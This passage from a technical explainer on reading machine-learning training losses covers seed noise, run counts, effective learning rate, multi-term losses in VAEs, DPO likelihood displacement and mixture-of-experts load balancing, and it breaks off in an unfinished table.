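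Publishing the forecast first prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the result. Beating the forecast is good news about the run, but without the margin we can't tell much about how accurate the method is. The margin is available for an earlier Marin forecast of the final loss of Delphi, a conventional model with 25 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the team predicted that loss to within 0.2% from smaller runs that together used 300 times less compute. At a loss of 2.25, that error would be about 0.005.

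With a forecast that accurate, a final loss 2% above it would be strong evidence of a fault, even if the curve had been smooth. A miss of 0.01 is harder to judge because it could be within the noise floor.

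## Comparing two runs

Suppose two training recipes end at held-out losses of 2.84 and 2.85. The first recipe is better only if both numbers measure the same thing, both runs had reached the same point in their learning-rate schedules, and a gap of 0.01 is larger than chance would produce between two runs of the same recipe. It makes sense to check these in that order, because the first check takes minutes and the last can require ten or more extra training runs.

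### The same text, scored the same way

If the two networks split text into tokens differently, the first step is to convert both losses to bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

In an invented example, two networks predict the same text. Network A has a loss of 3.00 nats per token, and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. Network B has a loss of 2.80 nats per token, and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. B has the lower loss per token, but A's loss per byte is about 5% lower, at 0.962 bits compared with 1.010 for B, so A predicts the text better.

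The conversion works only when both networks read the same text. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in three model families. A network that is equally uncertain about a Greek word and an English one therefore has a much lower loss per token in Greek. Bits per byte doesn't solve this, because the standard text encoding uses two bytes for a Greek letter and one for an English letter.

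Both runs need the same evaluation text, and neither should have trained on it. A hard passage in a shared text raises both losses, so most of its effect cancels in the difference between them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025), a study of how to train when data is scarce but computing power is not, scored every model on the same 1,024 sequences, about 4 million tokens.

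Even on the same text, two programs can average the loss over different tokens. Fine-tuning programs often mask the user's prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss. If 100 prompt tokens have an average loss of 3.0 and 100 answer tokens have an average loss of 1.0, a program that masks the prompt prints 1.0 and one that doesn't prints 2.0 for the same network. Most programs also join documents together and cut the result into sequences of equal length. Tokens near the start of a sequence are harder to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of shorter sequences, which raises the average. The printed number may also include a penalty, such as one on large weights, that only one of the runs uses.

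The easiest way to rule out all of these differences is to evaluate both final checkpoints with one script that computes plain cross-entropy on the same raw text. If the script doesn't reproduce a run's logged loss on its usual held-out set, that suggests the original program masked, packed or penalised something differently.

### The same point in the schedule

The invented runs in the previous section crossed because their learning rates came down at different times. Kim and colleagues saw real loss curves cross when they trained a network of 300 million weights on several passes over 200 million tokens of web text. They compared their best run at the usual weight decay of 0.1 with their best run at 1.6. The second run's loss fell much more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. The two runs also differed in learning rate and number of passes, but the same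 thing happened when the team raised only the weight decay.

Kim and colleagues conclude that only the loss at the end of training should count. They cite similar findings in earlier work on optimisers, including *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), where the ranking of two optimisers could reverse as the learning rate decayed.

Even finished runs can be misleading to compare if their learning-rate schedules differ. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 610 million weights on 49 billion tokens (80 per weight), lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero. Because of this schedule, it ended with a lower loss than the same network trained on 122 billion tokens (200 per weight) with a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak. If the longer run had also used a new dataset, its higher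 loss would have looked like evidence against that dataset.

Comparing two recipes can also lead to the wrong conclusion if each doesn't have settings that suit it. At a weight decay of 0.1, Kim and colleagues found that a network of 1.4 billion weights did worse than one of 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. When they also tuned the weight decay, the best value was 3.2 for both networks, and the larger one did better.

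Teams often save compute by comparing recipes on a small dataset, but the ranking can also reverse with more data. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of curves that show how a learning method's error changes with the amount of training data. It covers 265 datasets, mostly small tables like those used in business and medicine, and methods ranging from decision trees to simple neural networks. About 14% of all the curves, and 28% of those for the simple neural networks, clearly departed from the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns.

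Yan and colleagues also tested successive halving, a procedure that tries many candidates on a little data, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. Crossing curves made it harder for the procedure to find the best candidate. Two curves with regular shapes can also cross, so the 14% doesn't measure how often rankings reverse. The models tested were not language models, but for language models it still makes sense to repeat a comparison at two or three data sizes, and see whether the gap is shrinking, before relying on a ranking from small data.

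### Measuring the noise floor

After these checks, the remaining explanation for a small gap is chance. One can measure its effect by training the same recipe several times with different seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the final loss. Kim and colleagues did this with their 300-million-weight network, with five runs per condition.

| What varied between the five runs | Standard deviation of held-out loss |
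|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Five runs are too few to rank these three values, but fixing one source of randomness clearly didn't remove most of the noise. If the two sources had contributed independently, varying both would have given about 0.0105, the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two values. Kim and colleagues link their result to earlier work that found a small disturbance in training is enough to cause most of the variation in final loss.

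Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a second estimate in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They repeatedly trained a network with 124 million weights and measured the gap between each pair of loss curves, averaged over training. The gap was 0.011 when only the initial weights varied and 0.016 when only the data order did. For normally distributed noise, the average gap between two runs is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so these gaps correspond to standard deviations of about 0.010 and 0.014. Part of the data-order figure probably comes from differences in batch difficulty, because they used smoothed training loss and runs with different data orders read different batches at every step. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed held-out set.

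The noise floor also depends on the training settings. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues trained a network of 111 million weights with five seeds at each of many learning rates and schedules. They found little variation between seeds, except at high learning rates, where training became unstable. A noise floor measured at a low learning rate may therefore underestimate the noise at a high one, so a fair comparison needs an estimate for both.

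Liu and colleagues note that recent studies of optimisers routinely treat differences of about 0.01 as meaningful. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.0082, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0082 \approx 0.0116$. About 39% of pairs with identical recipes would then differ by at least 0.01.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The usual formula for the number of runs of each recipe is

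$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two $z$ values set the risks. A value of 1.96 for $z_{\alpha/2}$ gives a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and 0.84 for $z_\beta$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\Delta$. With $\sigma = 0.0082$ and $\Delta = 0.01$,

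$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.0082}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 10.5$$

so the comparison takes about 11 runs of each recipe, or 22 in all.

| Difference to detect | In standard deviations of a single pair's difference | Runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 0.4 | 43 |

Detecting a difference in loss half as large takes four times as many runs. One run of each recipe is enough to support a claimed difference of 0.05, but almost no one can do enough runs to support a claim of 0.005.

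The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the noise is roughly normal and equally large for both recipes, and that $\sigma$ is known. The last assumption is the weakest. Five runs with a standard deviation of 0.0082 give a 95% interval for $\sigma$ of about 0.005 to 0.024, so the required number of runs could be anywhere from 4 to nearly 90. When the table gives a small number of runs, estimating $\sigma$ from the compared runs themselves requires slightly more.

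Giving both recipes the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If the final losses of two runs with the same seed have a correlation $\rho$, the formula's result is multiplied by $1 - \rho$, so at $\rho = 0.8$ three pairs would be enough instead of eleven. Bergsma and colleagues used one seed for all their schedules, which made the warmups identical. How much sharing seeds helps depends on the change under test. Two networks with different layer sizes cannot start from the same weights, though they can still read the data in the same order. A few pairs are enough to show whether the correlation is high enough to save runs.

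Picking the best of many recipes needs more caution than comparing two. If ten recipes are equally good and each gets one run, the lowest loss will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.013 at this noise level. Training the winner again with new seeds removes this advantage.

### Fifty runs of one model family

Pythia is a family of open language models from EleutherAI, with one published run for each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Counting the original run at each of these sizes, all 50 runs lasted 143,000 steps and used the same settings. A new seed changed the initial weights. It also changed the training sequences, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences.

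Most of the results barely depended on the seed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise at around step 1,000 in every model size, and the larger models beat the smaller ones except on tests where all of them scored at chance. Small classifiers trained to read properties such as parts of speech from the networks' internal activations also improved at about the same steps in each run. Individual answers varied much more between seeds. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers, so two runs could have the same accuracy and still get different questions right.

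Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights, had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, so the loss curves alone were enough to identify them.

van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs in the weights themselves. They summarised every checkpoint with statistics such as the overall size and spread of its weights, then fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left the usual path long before their accuracy fell. This didn't provide a usable early warning, though, because forecasts of final accuracy became reliable only after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

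If two runs in ten go wrong at this size, a comparison with one run of each recipe has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. Repeating a run that spiked is reasonable if the team sets the rule before seeing the results and applies it to both recipes. Otherwise the team's preferred recipe gets more reruns. The team should also report how often each recipe spiked, because failing more often is a disadvantage that doesn't show up in the surviving runs.

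### When the score is noisier than the loss

The random seed can change a benchmark score far more than you would expect from these losses. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with 36 billion weights three times on the same Greek data, changing only the seed. The three runs had average accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on their Greek benchmark.

The margin of error usually quoted for a test of this size was ±3.4 points, which covers only the variation from choosing different questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation between training runs at roughly twice that margin. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter, so a formula based on the normal distribution is a rough guide at best.

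The repeat runs were still enough to overturn five conclusions that the pair had already written down. Their largest effect from single runs was 6.3 points, and they would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe for a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size. A 6.9-point difference between training recipes did survive. It also fell within the range of the three seeds, but it came from 15 separately trained models instead of one pair of models.

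Other measurements differed little between the models. All three wrote their reasoning in Greek, and its typical length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Anyone reporting loss, accuracy and answer length therefore needs a separate noise floor for each.

### When only one large run is affordable

The largest runs cost too much to repeat, so the noise floor has to come from smaller models trained with the same recipe. This can underestimate the risk of a loss spike. In PolyPythias, none of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes had a loss spike, while two of the ten at the largest size did.

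With one run of each recipe and a standard deviation of 0.0082, the losses must differ by about 0.023 to be significant at the 5% level. The true difference has to be about 0.032 for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. For smaller differences, the evidence has to come from networks of several sizes. In *Straight to Zero*, lowering the learning rate to zero instead of to 10% of its peak improved the loss by 0.81%, 0.67% and 1.56% in networks of 111 million, 610 million and 1.7 billion weights. At a loss of 2.5, an improvement of 0.67% is only 0.017, which is too small for one pair of runs to establish at this noise level. The evidence for the improvement is strong because it also appeared across batch sizes and datasets.

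In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether training networks with up to 7 billion weights on artificial bracket sequences for 500 steps, before the usual training on text, would improve their scores on ten benchmarks. They had to work mostly with single runs, and used three seeds for only one comparison, at 3 billion weights. For the rest, they averaged the difference in scores over the checkpoints from the second half of training, and called a gain stable if this average was larger than the difference's standard deviation across those checkpoints.

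That method smooths out the jitter between checkpoints, but it can't measure the noise between seeds. All checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and data order, so a lucky start could raise every one of them. The wider design protects better against this. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the bracket training with a control that spent the 500 extra steps on ordinary text, using 12 combinations of model size and training data. The bracket training did better in 10. If it made no difference and the combinations were independent, a result at least that good would occur about 2% of the time. The control's average score also stayed within 0.4 points of plain training at each size, which gives some idea of how much scores vary when little has changed.

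### Different recipes with the same curve

Matching loss curves don't show that two recipes were nearly the same, or that the settings in which they differed had no effect. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced matching curves with very different recipes.

They controlled the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights:

$$\eta^{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

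The size $\lVert W \rVert$ of a layer's weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. An update of a given length changes the matrix proportionally more when this size is small. A learning rate of 0.001 at size 50 therefore gives the same effective rate as 0.002 at size 100.

The main experiment compared four runs with the same initial weights and data order. The learning rate followed a warmup-stable-decay schedule in the first run, rose steadily in the second, fell steadily in the third and went up and down in waves in the fourth. After every update in the last three, the program rescaled the weights so that the effective learning rate matched the first run's. In a network of 124 million weights, the loss curves of these three runs differed from the first run's by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Over 26 comparisons, which included three optimisers, three datasets and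 networks of up to 1 billion weights, the average gap was always below 0.005. Changing the seed had produced gaps of 0.011 to 0.016.

The match depends on the design of the network. Without QK-Norm, the change that rescued Marin 32B, the average gap grew from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When Liu and colleagues also froze the adjustable scale factors in the other normalisation layers, the gap grew to 0.0184. The second increase is surprising because freezing the scale factors makes the network's output depend less on the size of its weights, which should improve the match. They cannot yet explain it. They claim a match only in the loss, since runs with matching curves may still differ in their weights, internal features and downstream performance.

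Ordinary training recipes with different settings can also produce nearly identical loss curves. Liu and colleagues trained one network with a weight decay of 0.1 and another with none. With the same learning rate, the two curves clearly differed. The team then adjusted the second network's learning rate at each step to match the first one's effective rate, raising it to about 0.04 before its final decay. The average gap between the curves fell to 0.0048. Someone who saw only these two curves could not tell which run had used weight decay.

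This also explains why runs with weight decay often have a higher loss than runs without it early in training, but a lower loss by the end. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, so the effective learning rate falls faster than the schedule does. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller and the effective rate higher. The extra progress shows in the loss only once the learning rate comes down, as in the river valley of the previous section.

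Formulas that predict a loss curve from the planned learning rate don't account for the effective rate. Liu and colleagues fitted one such formula to four runs, with and without weight decay, then used it to predict the curves of two runs trained with a method that holds the size of the weights constant. The typical error was 0.25, and it fell to 0.02 when they replaced the learning rate in the formula with the effective rate.

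Researchers who find that a new form of weight decay or a new optimiser lowers the loss should log the size of the weights in both runs. If the effective learning rates differ, they should rerun the baseline with its learning rate adjusted to match. If the gap then closes, the new method's advantage came from a better learning-rate schedule, which the old method could have used too.

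## Splitting a total loss into its terms

In the runs so far, the loss was nearly always a single quantity, cross-entropy. Many networks instead minimise a total made up of several terms:

$$L = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 + \dots + w_n L_n$$

Each $L_k$ is a loss term, and the designers choose its weight $w_k$. One term might measure the accuracy of the outputs while another penalises an unwanted side effect. A total of 5 can come from 4 + 1 or from 1 + 4, so a log needs to include the terms as well as the total.

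Three numbers are useful for each term. The raw value $L_k$ shows whether the network is improving on what the term measures. The weighted value $w_k L_k$ shows how much the term adds to the total. The size of the weighted gradient, $w_k \lVert \nabla L_k \rVert$, shows how strongly the term is acting on the network's parameters at that moment. Computing this size takes an extra backward pass for each term, so most teams would log it only every few hundred steps.

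The weighted value matters most when a term's weight changes during training. Suppose a term falls from 30 to 15 while the program raises its weight from 0.1 to 1. Its contribution to the total rises from 3 to 15, so the total may go up while the network gets better. For the same reason, the totals of two runs that use different weights don't show which run is better.

### Why a large term can have little influence

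A loss term can be large and still have little effect on training, because training depends on the term's gradient. For example, adding a constant 100 to a term raises its value but doesn't affect training. The irreducible part of cross-entropy acts like such a constant.

Gradients also depend on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?*, give an exact formula for squared error. If a squared-error loss over $N$ predicted values splits into separate parts, the gradient of part $k$ satisfies

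$$\lVert \nabla L_k \rVert^2 = \frac{4}{N}\, \kappa_k L_k$$

The sensitivity $\kappa_k$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to the weights in the direction of the remaining error. If two parts of the loss have the same value and one is 100 times as sensitive, its gradient is 10 times as large.

Nguyen and colleagues studied models that use a microscope image of tissue to predict how active each gene is at many points on the slide. They split the squared error into the error in each gene's average over the slide and the error in the variation around that average, which add up exactly to the total. In small networks with one hidden layer, the slide averages were typically more sensitive to changes in the weights throughout training, so the same amount of error produced stronger gradients in the averages than in the variation. This makes sense because a weight change that raises every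 prediction on a slide equally shifts the average but not the variation around it.

Even a term with a strong gradient may not fall, because all the terms act on the same weights. With two terms of weight 1, gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and very small steps, the first term changes at the rate

$$\dot{L}_1 = -\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2$$

If $g_1$ has length 1 and $g_2$ has length 3 and points the opposite way, the first term's rate of change is −1 + 3 = 2, so the term rises. A reader could explain this rise if the log included the angle between the gradients.

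A loss term can have an effect even when its gradient is near zero. For example, a penalty might apply only when the outputs exceed some limit. If the penalty works, the outputs stay below the limit, and the penalty's value and gradient are both close to zero. Without the penalty, the outputs might go far beyond the limit.

Retraining without a term, or with a different weight on it, shows what the term does. Many optimisers, including Adam, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling all the loss weights together would change almost nothing, and only their ratios matter. The comparison between runs should use the raw terms and some measurement outside the loss, and the difference has to exceed the noise floor.

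Nguyen and colleagues ran this test by giving the within-slide error more weight. On held-out slides, their small networks predicted the variation within slides better, and for most of training they also predicted the slide averages better. The same change raised a linear model's within-slide score from −0.04 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what a model gets by predicting no variation. Its overall score rose only from 0.50 to 0.52. The overall score is a poor guide here, because a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs each gene's average in the training data gets 0.43.

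Weak gradients can't explain the linear model's poor within-slide predictions, though, because its solution comes from a single formula with no gradient steps. Putting extra weight on one error changed which compromise between the two errors counts as best, and that may be part of why the extra weight helped the networks too.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress data and to generate new examples of it. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, with some random noise. Its decoder tries to turn the code back into the image. The loss has two terms:

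$$L = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln d(x \mid z)\right]}_{D} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, m(z)\right)}_{R}$$

$D$ is the reconstruction error, which is low when the decoder $d$ gives the image $x$ a high probability given its code $z$. $R$, the KL term, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for this image, $e(z \mid x)$, is from a distribution $m(z)$ that is the same for all images. To generate a new image, the program draws a code from $m(z)$ and runs the decoder on it. Training averages both terms over all the images.

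If $R$ is 0, every image gets the same distribution of codes, so the code carries no information about the image. A VAE that ignores its latent code, with a KL term of 0 and a reconstruction error of 100 nats, has the same total loss as one that uses its code, with a KL term of 30 nats and a reconstruction error of 70 nats.

A network that ignores its code can reach a low total loss if its decoder is powerful enough. Some decoders generate an image one pixel at a time, predicting each pixel from the ones before it, as a language model does with tokens. Such a decoder can learn what images generally look like without information about which image to produce.

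Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that the total can't separate these cases even in principle. (The ELBO is the total with its sign reversed.) If $H$ is the entropy of the data and $I$ is the amount of information that the code carries about the image, then

$$H - D \le I \le R$$

So $D + R$ can never be less than $H$. A flexible enough network can reach this minimum with any split of $H$ between the two terms, from $R = 0$ to $R = H$.

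"Fixing a Broken ELBO" demonstrates the problem on artificial data with a known source. A hidden variable took one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and noise partly obscured it, so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden value. A standard VAE reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its KL term was only 0.0002 nats. The same network, trained to keep its KL term at 0.5 nats, reproduced the data equally well, and its codes formed two clusters of about the right sizes. Dozens of different initial weights gave essentially the same results. However, choosing the target of 0.5 required knowledge of the true source.

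For a more realistic test, Alemi and colleagues trained 12 VAE designs on images of handwritten digits. They multiplied the KL term by a weight $\beta$ that ranged from 0.1 to 10. The table shows four runs of one design with a powerful decoder. The second-to-last column is the sum of the terms with equal weights, and the last column is the sum with the weights used in training.

| $\beta$ | KL term $R$ | Reconstruction error $D$ | $D + R$ | $D + \beta R$ |
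|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | 20.4 |

The first two runs have almost the same total, and both generated good new digits. With $\beta = 1.10$, the network did not use its code, and when it received an 8 it drew a 3. With $\beta = 1$, it usually kept the digit's identity and stroke width but redrew the details. This difference is visible in the KL term, which is 0.0004 nats with $\beta = 1.10$ and 6.2 nats with $\beta = 1$. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, so 0.0004 nats is too little to identify the digit, while 6.2 nats can encode the digit and some of its style.

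The last column shows the loss that training minimized. By that measure, the run with $\beta = 0.10$ looks about four times better than the run with $\beta = 1$. The $\beta = 0.10$ run copied its inputs almost pixel for pixel, but the new digits it generated were very poor.

Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting the two terms separately, which makes it possible to detect a code that the decoder ignores completely. A KL term, $R$, well above zero is weaker evidence that the code carries information, because $R$ is only an upper limit on the amount. It also doesn't show how the information is arranged.

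Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) claim in *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* that codes can be arranged very differently even when both terms are about the same. They trained VAEs with 32-number codes on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their own method encodes each reconstruction again and adds a loss term that penalises the distance between the new code and the original. They compared it with several alternatives, including "aggressive" training, which updates the encoder more often than the decoder. They counted a number in the code as active if its average value varied noticeably from one image to the next.

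| Method | $D$ | $R$ | Estimated information in the code | Active numbers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, constant KL weight | 86.46 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 6 |
| Neighbour embedding, squared distance | 87.02 | 2.55 | 2.39 | 26 |
| Aggressive, rising KL weight | 86.91 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 5 |
| Neighbour embedding, probability version | 87.27 | 1.69 | 0.47 | 6 |

In the first two rows, the KL term and the information are nearly equal, but one network spread the information over 26 numbers and the other concentrated it in 6. The last two rows show that the KL term is a weak measure of information. It differs by only 0.11 between them, while the estimated information differs by a factor of more than three.

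This is suggestive evidence, and the match isn't exact. The totals in the first pair differ by 0.73 nats, and because every model used the same seed, we don't know how much the total would vary between seeds. The label "active" can also include numbers that contribute little. A KL term of 2.55 nats shared among 26 numbers averages about 0.1 nats each, so many of them may do very little.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement matters when the code is used. They froze each decoder and searched for the code that best reproduced a given image. The search took about 16,200 iterations with the neighbour-embedding code, 26,900 with the standard VAE and 35,900 with aggressive training. Neither loss term measures how easy the code is to search, so someone who needs the code for another purpose should run a test like this. A simpler check is to swap the codes of two images and see how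 the reconstructions change.

### Direct preference optimisation

After its main training, a language model usually goes through preference training, which teaches it what kind of answer people want. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. One approach trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, with a KL penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a scoring model.

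DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this training, the reference model. For each answer it computes how much the log-probability has changed, $\Delta = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_{\text{chosen}} - \beta \Delta_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

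This loss has two components that one can log separately, though it isn't a weighted sum. It depends only on the difference between them, called the margin. In the following invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers start with a log-probability of −50.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 | |
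| Run A | −60 | −90 | 3 | 0.049 | 22,000 times lower |
| Run B | −40 | −70 | 3 | 0.049 | 22,000 times higher |

The two runs can have identical loss curves, and both models rank the chosen answer above the rejected one in every comparison. Yet run A made the chosen answer about 22,000 times less likely, a drop of 10 nats. If the answer is 100 tokens long, each token became only about 10% less likely on average. The lost probability must have moved to other answers, but the loss doesn't show which ones.

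Lowering the rejected answer's probability is also the easier way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the chosen answer starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1. Raising the chosen answer's probability to 1 adds only $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ to the difference between $\Delta_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rejected}}$. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to 0.0001 adds 6.9, and the gain grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss can therefore approach its minimum with the chosen answer at almost any probability.

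This explains why the loss permits a fall in the chosen answer, but the gradient of the loss still pushes that answer up. Why does it fall? The reason is again that both components act on the same weights. Write $a$ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $b$ for that of the rejected one. A small training step moves the weights in the direction $a - b$, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

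$$a \cdot (a - b) = \lVert a \rVert^2 - a \cdot b$$

This is negative whenever $a \cdot b$ is larger than $\lVert a \rVert^2$. If the two answers are similar, pushing the rejected one down also pushes the chosen one down. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $\lVert a - b \rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen answers' probability likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers, and repeated each experiment with ten different prompts.

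The size of the fall in a preferred answer's probability is a poor measure of the harm. Training Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the average probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of that probability went to variants with the same meaning, such as lower-case "yes". Training OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, a Google model, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44, but some of it again went to "yes".

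Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing harmful requests. They had each model write two answers to every request and marked refusals as better than other answers. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a separate model picked the better one. DPO lowered the loss, but training the models to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new requests were similar.

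To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that it computes just before predicting each token. Let $h^+$ be the sum of these lists over the chosen answer and $h^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

$$h^+ \cdot h^- - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition on $a$ and $b$ above, with embeddings in place of gradients, and computing it takes only one pass over the data. Razin and colleagues took five groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the falls.

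Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. This is good evidence that similar pairs caused the problem, because the filtered training improved the models rather than only doing less harm.

Longer training does not necessarily reverse the fall. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) followed individual answers while they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise forum posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three passes. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, but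 in only 34.7% after four.

Pipano and colleagues' replacement for DPO strengthens the pull towards the reference model when an answer becomes less likely. With it, only 4.21% of the falling answers fell in every later pass, and the model's win rate was still 51.0% after four passes. An unchanged model would score 50%, so the method prevented the decline but barely improved the model, possibly in part because they hadn't tuned its settings. The 99.63% comes from one model and one dataset, but it is a reason for a team whose chosen answers fall in the first pass to look at the model's outputs before continuing.

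A common remedy is to add the ordinary cross-entropy of the chosen answer as a second term with weight $\alpha$. This gives a true weighted sum, and Cho and colleagues show how easily one term can dominate it. The push on the chosen answer's log-probability is

$$\beta\, \sigma\left(\beta\Delta_{\text{rejected}} - \beta\Delta_{\text{chosen}}\right) + \alpha$$

The first part, which comes from DPO, can never exceed 0.1 when $\beta = 0.1$. It starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.005 by the time the margin reaches 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the added term therefore pushes the chosen answer 20 times as hard as DPO at the start and about 200 times as hard later. If the program averages the cross-entropy over a 100-token answer instead of summing it, the added push is only 0.01, and DPO is stronger at first. Two teams that both report $\alpha = 1$ may therefore have trained very differently if one summed the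 cross-entropy and the other averaged it.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding this term also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering the data did. During any DPO run, a log of the average $\Delta_{\text{chosen}}$ shows whether the chosen answers are becoming less probable. To find out which answers are becoming more probable instead, one has to sample the model's answers to some prompts and read them.

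### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Without any correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a small number of experts, and the others learn little. A load-balancing term discourages this:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

$E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. If all experts receive equal shares, the term is 1. If one of 32 experts receives every token and the router assigns it probability 1 each time, the term is 32.

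In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) gave this term a weight of 0.002 in their largest models. When the router is balanced, the term adds 0.002 to the total, less than 0.1% of a typical language-model loss. The term is there to stop the router from collapsing, so its small size doesn't mean it can be left out.

A value close to 1 means that the experts get equal work. It doesn't mean that they have learned different things. The value also depends heavily on which tokens the program counts together. Suppose a batch has one German and one Korean text of equal length, and the model has two experts.

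| Routing | Term computed for each text | Term computed for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
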